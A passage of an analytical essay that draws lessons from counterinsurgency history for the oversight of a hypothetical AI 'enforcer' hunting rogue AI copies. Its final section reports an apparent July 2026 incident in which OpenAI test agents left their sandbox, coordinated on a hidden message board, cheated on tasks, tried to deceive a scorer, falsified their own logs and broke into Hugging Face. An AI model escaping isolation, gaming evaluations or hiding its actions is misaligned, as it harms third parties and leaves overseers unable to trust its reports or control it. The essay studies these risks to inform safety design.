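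The figures are uncertain partly because of the powers the army had received. The same soldiers arrested people, questioned them and controlled much of the evidence of what happened to them.

### A war without limits

The army's role grew beyond policing. In the Constantine region alone, the authorities had moved 175,000 people from their homes by November 1957. The Fifth Bureau, a psychological warfare branch, ran propaganda campaigns, and the army trained Algerian political commissars and youth instructors. General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief, signed a directive that organised the commissars into cells like those of the FLN. Paul Bailly, an air force general, warned that psychological action could lead to political commissars and totalitarian rule.

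Officers also began to choose political goals for Algeria. Several wanted a "New Algeria" where everyone would remain French, Muslims and Europeans would have equal rights, and the big landowners would lose land. These goals were more egalitarian than earlier colonial policy, though the officers' methods were often brutal. Colonel Antoine Argoud, who wanted land reform, once made fifty men from a town suspected of sheltering rebels lie in front of an armoured car while it shelled the houses of the accused. Trinquier told a newspaper in 1958 that "we must make the population docile and manageable".

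The doctrine gave no clear reason to stop at Algeria's borders. Jacques Hogard, an officer who had taught under Lacheroy, wrote that the world had been in one continuous war since 1917 and that peace no longer existed. He thought France itself was in an early phase of revolutionary war. His evidence included communist-led strikes ten years earlier, in 1947, although the French Communist Party had initially supported the war in Algeria. When supporters of the doctrine found no sign of subversion, they could say that communists worked in secret.

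The doctrine made every political question in France a military one. Hogard rejected negotiation because he thought it would only strengthen the rebels. To officers who agreed, a government that wanted to negotiate would seem to be helping the enemy, even if it had been elected to negotiate.

The owners of an AI enforcer would need a way to decide when the hunt was over. If they treated every normal-looking server as a possible hiding place, they could never be sure they had removed the last rogue copy. They would do better to set a limit in advance, such as a number of months without a confirmed infection, after which the enforcer would lose its special permissions.

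### From May 1958 to the OAS

On 13 May 1958 settler activists stormed the main government building in Algiers. Army officers took over the movement and demanded that Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader of the Free French, replace the prime minister. Trinquier helped set up a Committee of Public Safety in the city. In France, General Lionel-Max Chassin threatened to march on Paris with 15,000 men, then tried and failed to seize the government offices in Saint-Étienne. The threat of a military revolt worked, and de Gaulle came to power on 1 June.

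These officers had hoped de Gaulle would keep Algeria French, but in September 1959 he offered Algerians self-determination. The following January, settlers put up barricades in Algiers with help from Lieutenant-Colonel Jean Gardes, the head of the Fifth Bureau. The authorities arrested Gardes, and de Gaulle then abolished the bureau.

In April 1961 four retired generals, including Salan, seized Algiers. Most of the army did not join them. Many commanders waited to see what would happen, and conscripts who heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios refused to obey the rebels. The putsch collapsed within four days. Courts later sentenced Lacheroy and Argoud to death in their absence.

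Salan went on to lead the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), in which officers and settlers carried out bombings and assassinations in Algeria and mainland France. Officers who had hunted the FLN for using terrorism against the French state now belonged to a secret organisation that did the same. Their methods had become very similar to the FLN's, but they still wanted Algeria to be French, while the FLN wanted independence.

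At the start of the war they were fighting to keep Algeria French on behalf of the government. By 1961 they put this goal above the government's authority and were prepared to kill for it. The OAS even claimed that de Gaulle and President Eisenhower were communist agents, because neither supported continued French rule.

An AI enforcer could reason the same way if its owners ordered it to stop. Engineers have a reason to make it suspicious of shutdown orders, because a rogue AI might trigger the kill switch. But if it judged an order by whether stopping seemed wise, it could conclude that the rogue had deceived or captured the enforcer's owners. An enforcer that obeyed any properly signed order, even when copies of the rogue remained, would be safer.

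### Did the methods change the aims?

Many of these officers had strong political views before they met the Viet Minh. Chassin had belonged to an anti-communist network inside the army in the 1930s. Former officers of the army of Vichy, the French government that collaborated with Nazi Germany, were especially common in the Fifth Bureau. Peter Paret's *French Revolutionary Warfare from Indochina to Algeria* (1964) traced part of the doctrine back to French colonial officers before the First World War who wanted military control over civil affairs. One of them, Hubert Lyautey, wrote in the 1890s of the army as a force for national renewal. So the doctrine probably attracted officers who already wanted a political role and gave others a reason to seek one.

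Settler pressure also mattered, since settlers began both the May 1958 uprising and the barricades, but it does not explain everything the officers wanted. According to an internal army study, the settlers' racism was obstructing integration, and some officers who wanted to keep Algeria also wanted to take away the settlers' privileges.

Fear of another abandonment probably explains more. Officers who had lived through defeat in 1940 and Indochina and the humiliating withdrawal from Suez in 1956 were determined to win this time. Many blamed politicians for the loss of Indochina. An officer could rebel for this reason without believing anything Lacheroy taught. The doctrine may still have strengthened this fear, because it required officers to win over villagers by promising that France would stay. If France left, the FLN might kill the villagers who had believed the promise.

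Finch accepts that the doctrine cannot by itself account for the torture or the revolts, but argues that its logic of escalation gave officers the push they needed to intervene in politics. The British army fought similar wars without developing a comparable theory about security at home. This fits Finch's argument, but Britain's colonial wars were also smaller, and none was fought in territory that was legally part of Britain, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the doctrine from that of the higher stakes in Algeria.

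Brazil is a useful comparison because it had no colony to lose. According to *Counterinsurgency, military education, and the erosion of apolitical professionalism* (2018), counterinsurgency ideas there developed into a doctrine of national security that guided the army's decision to seize power in 1964. But the Brazilian army had removed governments before, so it too may have adopted a doctrine that suited its existing habits.

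Only part of the French army ever supported the doctrine. The historian Terrence Peterson tells Brittain in *The astonishing legacy of French counter insurgency doctrine* that its supporters had formed a "strong minority consensus" by 1956. Reports from Arzew describe many officers and sergeants as hostile to psychological warfare. Some students there disliked the idea of a "revolutionary army" because it sounded Marxist.

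Most of the soldiers who fought in Algeria stayed loyal, including many who had used the same methods as the rebels. This is good evidence that using an enemy's methods is not enough to change a soldier's aims. But the doctrine's supporters were overrepresented in the revolts, so believing that the enemy was everywhere may have mattered more than copying its methods.

The evidence that the army accumulated power is stronger. Civilians gave it control of the police in Algiers for an emergency, and sixteen months later officers based in the city helped to bring down a government. They needed troops, administrative control and a political crisis to do this, but they did not need to resemble the FLN. An enforcer with access to millions of machines would similarly be dangerous even if its aims had not changed, because anyone who took control of it would also have that access.

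### Whether matching the enemy wins wars

The French officers assumed that they had to use the enemy's own methods. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) seems to support them. It covers wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. Arreguín-Toft measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving.

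He then classified each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, mainly by attacking or resisting its armed forces. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what Arreguín-Toft calls *barbarism*, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially by harming civilians.

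| Stronger side | Weaker side | Type of war | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Same approach | Stronger side |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Opposite approaches | Weaker side |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Opposite approaches | Weaker side |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Same approach | Stronger side |

The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Arreguín-Toft thinks the main reason is that wars with opposite approaches last longer, which gives the stronger side's public more time to turn against the war. They lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others.

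The 63% comes from only 22 wars, of which the weaker side won 14. If it had lost three of those, each side would have won 11. The 76% is only slightly higher than the stronger side's win rate of about 71% across all the wars he classified.

The theory also does not explain much of the long-term trend. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) gives figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, in which the stronger side's share of victories fell from 88% in 1800–1849 to 49% in 1950–1999. He attributes this to wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, which rose from about 6% of the total to 22%. If the stronger side's success rate in each type of war had stayed the same, that increase would have lowered its share of victories by only about six percentage points. Stronger sides also began to lose more of the wars in which both sides used the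 same approach. They won 18 (60%) of the 30 such wars in his list that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded result, compared with roughly 80% of earlier ones.

Two sides with the same approach may also behave very differently. Two regular armies that obey the laws of war count as using the same approach, but so do guerrillas who attack only soldiers and a government that responds by killing villagers. A false gang that copied the Mau Mau closely but spared civilians would not count as using barbarism. The data therefore cannot show that a hunter gains by acting like its target.

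Arreguín-Toft discusses imitation mostly between states or movements in similar positions. He quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's claim that "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". After 1945, in Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States and the Soviet Union both built armies for fast mechanised war, while rebels in Algeria and Cuba copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China. Strong states and guerrillas each learned from the successful members of their own group, so the two groups became less alike.

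He thinks barbarism can win a war but ruins the chances of political control afterwards, so he does not recommend it. He prefers well-trained forces that can tell fighters from civilians, and a public that expects a long war. In Vietnam, small units of US Marines lived in villages and defended them alongside local volunteers. He considers this militarily effective and within the laws of war, but it was slow.

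The Algerian war counts against the idea that an army wins by matching its enemy's methods. Arreguín-Toft lists it as a war in which both sides used the same approach and the stronger side lost. He argues that torture helped the French win quickly in Algiers, but that once the public learned of it, opposition grew in France and so did resistance in Algeria. The French army had largely beaten the guerrillas in the field by 1961, but Algeria became independent in July 1962.

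## American special operations against al-Qaeda in Iraq

The American general Stanley McChrystal later cited the French in Algeria as a warning against torture. In autumn 2003 he took command of a secretive special operations task force in Iraq, a few months after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. The task force's main enemy soon became al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose leader, the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, wanted to start a civil war between the country's Sunni and Shia Muslims.

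According to Big Think's *Taliban Great Networkers*, McChrystal concluded that "to defeat a networked enemy we had to become a network ourselves", while keeping the army's professionalism and technology. He wanted to match the enemy's speed and organisation but not its brutality, so the task force is a useful test of whether a hunter can adopt some of its target's traits without the others.

### Why the task force was too slow

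The task force originally trained for hostage rescues and other rare missions. The Wilson Quarterly's *Learning From Al Qaeda* (2011) describes how the task force's commanders first drew al-Qaeda in Iraq on a whiteboard as if it were an army, with Zarqawi at the top and lieutenants and foot soldiers below him. The drawing made less sense as they learned more about the group. Relationships and reputations held it together, according to Nextgov's *Wired For War, Taliban Style* (2011).

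In Brookings' *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), the transcript of a public interview, McChrystal explained why killing the leaders would not stop a group like al-Qaeda in Iraq. Baghdad at times had 14 car bombs a day, and for each one somebody had to choose a target, build the bomb, find a driver and film the explosion for propaganda. The task force therefore went after the middle managers who kept this work going. According to *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018), which draws on interviews with the task force's commanders, they wanted to remove these managers faster than the group could replace them, so that the replacements would be younger and less experienced. This would work less well against a rogue AI, because a new copy is as capable as the one it replaces.

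Information moved through the task force too slowly for such a campaign. Its teams sent captured phones and documents to headquarters in bags, and when McChrystal took over, he found a room full of unopened bags.

### From one raid to the next

The task force worked in a cycle of five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. *Finding* a target meant identifying it, and *fixing* it meant establishing where it was at that moment. Soldiers then *finished* the target by capturing or killing it. They *exploited* the raid by questioning prisoners and collecting phones and papers, and *analysed* what they had learned to find the next target.

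Different organisations had been responsible for different steps, and each tried to perfect its own part before passing it on. Soldiers might know nothing about a place except its address. McChrystal put analysts from the CIA and other intelligence agencies in the same rooms as the soldiers, and persuaded the agencies to share information they had usually kept to themselves. He also sent officers to sit beside the drone pilots in the United States. One pilot had flown away from a target because bad weather was approaching, although the task force would rather have lost the drone.

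McChrystal also let junior commanders decide what to raid and when. He had the equipment to watch every operation and speak to every squad, but he thought waiting for his orders would take too long and that the people on the spot understood more than he did.

At first the task force could take two weeks to launch a raid based on what soldiers had found in the previous one. By 2006 it could do this three times in a night. McChrystal says it carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

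Better equipment explains part of the increase. A traditional raid needed about 120 people, 100 of whom guarded the surroundings or supported the rest. With drone surveillance, 20 were enough, so the same 120 people could raid six targets. If every raid had benefited this much, drones would account for a sixfold increase and other changes for the remaining factor of nearly three.

The task force therefore came to resemble its enemy in speed and organisation, and its commanders say that al-Qaeda in Iraq forced them to change. But they did not have to copy al-Qaeda directly. McChrystal's model for delegating decisions was Horatio Nelson, the British admiral, who prepared his captains well and then let them fight their own ships. The task force also became less secretive towards the rest of the government, whereas the false gangs in Kenya and Rhodesia had hidden from most of their own side.

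People kept approving raids even as the pace increased. McChrystal moved the decisions closer to the target, and an AI enforcer's owners could similarly let trained staff on duty approve each entry into a machine. But even three raids in a night leave a few hours for each, and the Qwen model in Palisade Research's test needed less time than that to reach its next machine.

### Whether the raids reduced the violence

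Shultz's figures show that the number of raids rose long before the violence fell.

| Period | Raids per month | Violent incidents per week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 18 | About 600 |
| August and September 2006 | 300 | More than 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | About 300 | Nearly 1,800 |
| 2009 | 60 to 90 | Fewer than 200 by the end of the year |

The violence kept rising for about a year after the task force reached 300 raids a month. The raids may still have prevented something worse. Commanders told Shultz that they had sensed al-Qaeda in Iraq "cracking" by the end of 2006, and that intercepted messages and interrogations later confirmed this. But they were judging their own work, and McChrystal admitted that they could not measure the damage precisely because they never knew how many managers the group had.

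At about the same time, Sunni tribes that had tolerated or helped the insurgents turned against them in a movement called the Awakening, and their local forces eventually had more than 90,000 members. In Anbar province, where the movement began, violent incidents fell from 450 a week in early January 2007 to about 150 four months later. The United States also sent 30,000 extra troops in what became known as the surge. General David Petraeus, who commanded the surge, says in Small Wars Journal's *Reflections on the "Counterinsurgency Decade"* that his forces set up 77 additional posts in the Baghdad area so that soldiers could live among the people they were protecting.

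Shultz cites a study which concluded that, without the Awakening, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the surge ended. The raids cannot have been enough by themselves, and McChrystal agrees. The writer Max Boot told him that the task force was very good at its job but strategically irrelevant, and McChrystal came to think this was largely right. In his view, the raids began to have a lasting effect only when other forces could hold the raided areas.

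The effect did not last after the Americans left. The Iraqi government had promised jobs to the Awakening's fighters but gave them to fewer than 10,000, and some of the others joined the insurgents. What remained of al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered, became the Islamic State and captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in 2014.

### Camp Nama

The task force also abused prisoners. Human Rights Watch (2006) identified some of the worst cases at Camp Nama, the task force's off-limits detention centre at Baghdad airport. The Washington Times (2006) describes four interrogation rooms there, including a black room used for the harshest treatment. The abuse included beatings, exposure to extreme cold and death threats, according to Human Rights Watch. In a New York Times investigation summarised by China Daily (2006), critics inside the US Department of Defense said these methods produced little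 useful information.

The faster raids cannot have started this abuse. Camp Nama operated through most of 2003 and 2004, when the task force still thought 18 raids a month was a lot. Secrecy and permissive legal advice are more likely causes. An interrogator quoted in *No Blood, No Foul*, Human Rights Watch's collection of soldiers' accounts, said that military lawyers had told staff in early 2004 that they did not have to follow the Geneva Conventions. Soldiers who tried to report abuse were threatened or ignored. A military spokesman told The Washington Times that the conventions had always applied to detainees.

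McChrystal says the enemy's brutality was another pressure. Soldiers who had found torture chambers, or whose partners had been tortured and killed, were tempted to mistreat prisoners themselves. He opposed this because torture "corrodes the force" and because news of abuse helps the enemy recruit. Many foreign fighters said they had come to Iraq because of the photographs from Abu Ghraib, another American prison. He told his troops that he would court-martial anyone who abused a detainee and expel them from the task force. He is not a neutral witness, though, since some of the abuse at Camp Nama happened after he took command.

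The new way of working also gave the task force a practical reason to treat prisoners better, because each raid depended on what prisoners said. Although the task force could mount three successive raids in a night, its best-known success, the killing of Zarqawi in June 2006, came partly from weeks of patient conversation with one prisoner. Interrogators talked to him about his family and his shame at al-Qaeda's killings, and he helped them find Zarqawi's spiritual adviser.

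### Mistakes at high speed

McChrystal says that the raids became more accurate as they became more frequent, but he gives no figures for how often soldiers entered the wrong house. Even if accuracy improved greatly, more families could have been raided by mistake. For example, if half of the 18 raids in August 2004 and a tenth of the 300 in August 2006 had gone to the wrong house, the number of mistakes would have risen from 9 to 30. An enforcer's owners should therefore track how many machines it damages by mistake as well as its error rate.

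McChrystal acknowledges that some early raids, though successful, may have caused more problems than they solved for the regular forces in the area. He also says that a soldier in body armour who enters a home at midnight and doesn't speak the language looks like a Martian.

In July 2009, soon after he took command in Afghanistan, McChrystal ordered his officers to limit air strikes on houses where civilians might be. But he also quadrupled the special operations forces there and more than quadrupled their missions. He could therefore restrict the most destructive weapons without slowing the raids, although more raids meant more chances to enter the wrong home.

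### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Iraq

McChrystal restricted air strikes because he believed that civilian deaths turned people against his forces. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro tested a similar belief about Iraq. They combined records of 168,730 insurgent attacks with Iraq Body Count's list of civilian deaths, week by week, for all 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. They looked at civilians killed in fighting between insurgents and the American-led Coalition or the Iraqi government, and left out sectarian murders.

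A simple comparison would be misleading, because places with heavy fighting have both more attacks and more civilian deaths. Condra and Shapiro got round this by relying on the element of chance in civilian deaths, since whether a stray bullet hits somebody depends largely on who happens to be standing there. The number of attacks in a district one week strongly predicted the number in the next (a correlation of 0.95), but the number of civilians the Coalition killed barely predicted the next week's number (0.04).

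Their main model used changes from week to week, which removes lasting differences between districts:

a(t) − a(t−1) = α × [c(t−1) − c(t−2)] + β × [n(t−1) − n(t−2)] + controls

Here a is the number of attacks per 100,000 people, c is the number of civilians the Coalition killed, and n is the number the insurgents killed. The estimate for α was 0.0027, so more attacks followed when the Coalition killed civilians. The estimate for β was −0.017, so fewer attacks followed when insurgents killed them.

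Condra and Shapiro also compared weeks in which districts had experienced similar levels and trends of violence over the previous five weeks. They estimated that each civilian killed by the Coalition led to 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, so in an average district of about 277,000 people it would lead to about 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted two to five weeks.

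The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The estimate of 0.16 is about 60 times the estimate from the main model, which would give only 0.015 extra attacks for the same incident. The methods used different samples, but the gap is still very large.

The evidence that killing civilians also hurt the insurgents is weaker, because the matched comparison could not rule out the possibility of no effect. Condra and Shapiro say that a typical incident caused by insurgents led to about 3.6 fewer attacks in a mid-sized, religiously mixed district, but their estimates imply only about 0.4. Their summary also says that people in mixed districts did not react against the Coalition, but their tables show that those people did.

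They explain the results by the information civilians gave coalition forces. These forces could win almost any battle but had trouble finding insurgents, so they depended on tips. They usually wanted two independent sources before a raid, so one or two people who stopped talking could protect a whole group of insurgents. Frank Kitson, who ran the false gangs in Kenya, had likewise written that defeating such an enemy consists largely of finding him.

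Condra and Shapiro could not test this directly because records of tips were secret, but the types of attack fit the explanation. Shootings and roadside bombings, which neighbours can often see insurgents preparing, increased after the Coalition killed civilians. Rocket and mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, decreased. The effects also came mainly from cities, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and informers are harder to identify. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, a later paper by Wright, Condra and colleagues, used declassified records from Afghanistan and found that civilians gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed them, which supports the part of the argument about harm by insurgents.

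### Russian shelling in Chechnya

Lyall's conclusion in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) seems to contradict Condra and Shapiro's. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near villages and towns in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, when Russia was fighting separatist and Islamist insurgents there. The strikes, which Arreguín-Toft would call barbarism, killed at least 265 people.

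Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random. Most of the shells came from a base that followed a Russian practice of firing at irregular times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. He attributed most of the rest to accidents and drunken soldiers. He then matched each shelled village with an unshelled one of similar size, poverty, altitude and recent violence. For instance, he compared Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people shelled in June 2005, with Guni, which had 710.

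| Average number of insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks per village, or 24% of the earlier level in the shelled villages. Across all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 136. Lyall also found no sign that the insurgents had moved to villages within five kilometres.

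Lyall suggested that the shelling might have disrupted the insurgents' supplies, or that villagers might have blamed the insurgents for attracting it and pressed them to stop, but he did not have the data to tell which. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) questioned whether the shelling was random. The matching deals with part of this objection, but Russian commanders may have known things about the villages that Lyall could not measure.

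The study also covers only the 90 days after each strike, so it cannot show whether shelling helped Russia in the long run or worked better than winning the villagers' support. Even in the short term, the shelling killed far more people than it saved. Lyall estimated that the attacks it prevented would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied Chechens.

Both studies depend on what people chose to report. *Strategic Reporting* uses a mathematical model to show that governments have more reason to hide illegitimate violence when it would lose them a lot of support. The most damaging incidents may therefore be missing from the data, and researchers would then underestimate how much such violence harms a government's cause.

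### When restraint pays

The results from Iraq and Chechnya can both be right, probably because the Coalition needed information from civilians and the Russian gunners did not. An American raid usually began with information, which frightened or angry people could withhold, whereas gunners firing at random lost nothing when villagers stopped talking. The difference in time span does not explain the results, since the increase in Iraq lasted at most five weeks, well within Lyall's 90 days.

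Another difference is that Chechen groups were mostly local, so villagers could put pressure on men they knew, while Iraqi groups moved their fighters around, which gave any one neighbourhood less influence over them. The scale of the violence may also have mattered. A few accidental deaths may make people angry, but heavy, repeated shelling may make them too frightened to act on their anger.

Restraint therefore helps when the hunter depends on bystanders' cooperation, though this is an inference from two very different wars, and neither study tested it directly. Condra and Shapiro expected a different pattern where insurgents are short of fighters rather than afraid of informers. They thought Afghanistan was such a place, and that civilians there punished insurgents less than Iraqis did.

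A rogue AI that can copy itself is unlikely to run short of copies. Its main weakness would be that it can be found, so in this respect hunting it would be more like the war in Iraq. The owners of infected machines might notice unusual traffic or a large electricity bill, and cloud companies would have records of who rented which processors. If the enforcer had a reputation for wiping working systems, owners might hide an infection to protect their data, and companies might refuse to hand over records without a court order.

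Treating the owners of infected computers harshly would also put less pressure on a rogue AI than shelling may have put on the Chechen insurgents, because an owner cannot persuade the program to leave. Fear might still make some owners patch or disconnect their machines, but a warning might achieve the same without the damage.

An enforcer gains less from restraint as it becomes more independent. If it could search every network and break into any machine without help, its owners would lose a practical reason to spare bystanders, and restraint would depend on law or conscience. One way to avoid this is to keep the enforcer dependent on purpose, for example by letting it enter a machine only with information or access from the machine's owner. That would slow it down, and it would not work where the rogue AI controlled the machine without the owner's knowledge.

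Bystanders also have to know who harmed them. In Iraq, the effect of civilian deaths depended on which side had caused them. If an enforcer worked in secret and people blamed the rogue AI for the damage, the enforcer's owners could be careless without losing the public's cooperation. The Selous Scouts exploited this kind of confusion in Rhodesia. If the enforcer left a signed notice on every machine it entered, its owners would have to answer for their mistakes.

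## AI against AI in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its defenders depended on AI models that other companies controlled, much as the American raids in Iraq had depended on what civilians chose to tell the soldiers. The models refused to help. The intrusion was one of the first attacks on a real company in which AI agents worked on both sides.

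### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to see what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access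 to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use did not give them a way in. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find clues about how the scorer worked. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, though METR found one that judged it malicious and stayed out. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

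According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

An AI enforcer would work under conditions similar to those of the attacking agents. About 95% of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. An enforcer would also need persistence and would run with its cyber filters off, and removing every copy of a rogue AI might be impossible. If its owners judged it by an automatic count of removals, it might learn to falsify the count.

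After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. These could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Guardrails can therefore do much to prevent this kind of attack, and defenders who loosen them take a real risk.

### How Hugging Face used AI

A language model that Hugging Face used to sort through its security alerts first drew attention to the intrusion. Hugging Face then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

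Hugging Face started this analysis with leading commercial models, which it did not name. The work required submitting large amounts of attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

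The switch is a small case of convergence in permissions. The material its opponent had left behind led Hugging Face to change from models with strict guardrails to one that would do the work. But the company only needed the model to read hostile code, and didn't give it permission to break into anything.

It is less clear that AI stopped the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

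OpenAI was slower to react, but its delay wasn't caused by a model refusing to help. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the test, and the staff on call decided the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the shared service offline, replaced it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The owners of an AI enforcer that kept losing might blame its restraints for delays caused by their own decisions.

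### Delangue's case for equal capabilities

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, as saying that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders "need the same capabilities". During an attack, he said, a defender needs tools that will examine malicious code and a provider that will not flag the defender's account. He considered open models the fastest way to give everyone these capabilities.

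Vermeer similarly argued that a restrained hunter/killer AI might lose to an unrestrained target. But Hugging Face's experience supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's, because the commercial models failed at analyzing an attack, and the company did not need to carry one out.

The skills needed for attack and defense overlap. A model that can explain how malicious code works has much of the knowledge needed to write it. Defenders also sometimes have to attack their own systems to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. So defenders may well need models with the same knowledge as the attackers' models, but they can still limit what their own models do with it.

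Delangue has a stake in the question, because his business is built around open models and he had already opposed restricting them. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

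Delangue also thought that his company had caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved, and that this showed how important speed would be. The next day OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own test agents, so there had been no humans waiting to take over. He may still be right about speed, but this attack is weak evidence for his view because most of the attackers stopped on their own.

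The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so Hugging Face made a modest change to respond faster. Its alerts now call a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, and a person still decides what to do.

### Analysis agents that took their subjects' view

METR had the same difficulty with filters. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not read them all in six days. It gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. The model's cyber filters interfered with the work until OpenAI switched them off, which METR described as crucial. For some of the work, OpenAI also supplied a version without any guardrails. METR therefore needed the company it was investigating to remove the restrictions on its tool. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents.

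METR found that its analysis agents would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false, harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to look again, it replied that the original account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner.

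The material an enforcer handles could change it, and this looks like an example. If reading about the attackers made the analysis agents sympathise with them, the agents' own aims would have started to shift. METR could not rule this out, and suggested that the transcripts might have made its agents more likely to think of colluding with other AIs. But it noticed no case of an analysis agent lying, and it had no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played down the deception.

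Poor judgement is a simpler explanation. The analysis agents also made mistakes that protected nobody. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR got somewhat better work from them by changing its instructions. The attackers had also described their actions as research and as help for their peers, and a careless reader could repeat this description without sharing their aims.

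Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company. If that model were just as lenient, GPT-5.6 Sol's loyalty to copies of itself would be an unlikely cause. They could also give GPT-5.6 Sol records of human hackers to see whether it adopts the view of anyone it reads about.

Even an innocently lenient enforcer might read a rogue copy's notes, accept that the copy had permission to be on a machine, and leave it there. This would make the enforcer less effective but not more ruthless. The greater danger is that if the enforcer's owners used AI agents to review its records, those agents might accept its excuses for damaging a stranger's computer. METR's agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and METR admits that it often had to rely on them because checking was so hard.

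Rogue agents can also leave behind material that others can use directly. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. They were taking a hacking test, so they had a reason to use what they found. METR's agents had the job of reading and describing copies of old records. An enforcer would resemble both groups, because it would have to study a rogue AI's tools while having the access needed to use them.

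### Loosened guardrails and unchanged aims

Hugging Face and OpenAI did nearly all of their response work on systems they owned. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 of the folders they had used for messages. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack and restricted access to their weights.

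The agents were launching part of their attack from a computing environment they had broken into, which belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. It could have tried to break into the environment too, but it would then have been attacking another victim. It instead contacted Modal to have the agents locked out, a simple example of the defender's advantage.

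Hugging Face's defenders therefore took on only one of the four traits, speed. They did not need stealth or anyone else's machines, and Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly within a week. They used a model with looser guardrails, but they used it to explain the attack.

This is limited evidence that aims stay the same when guardrails are loosened, because the analysis was short and the agents doing it had nothing to gain from the outcome. A months-long hunt in which the owners repeatedly rewarded the most successful versions of an enforcer would be a much harder test.

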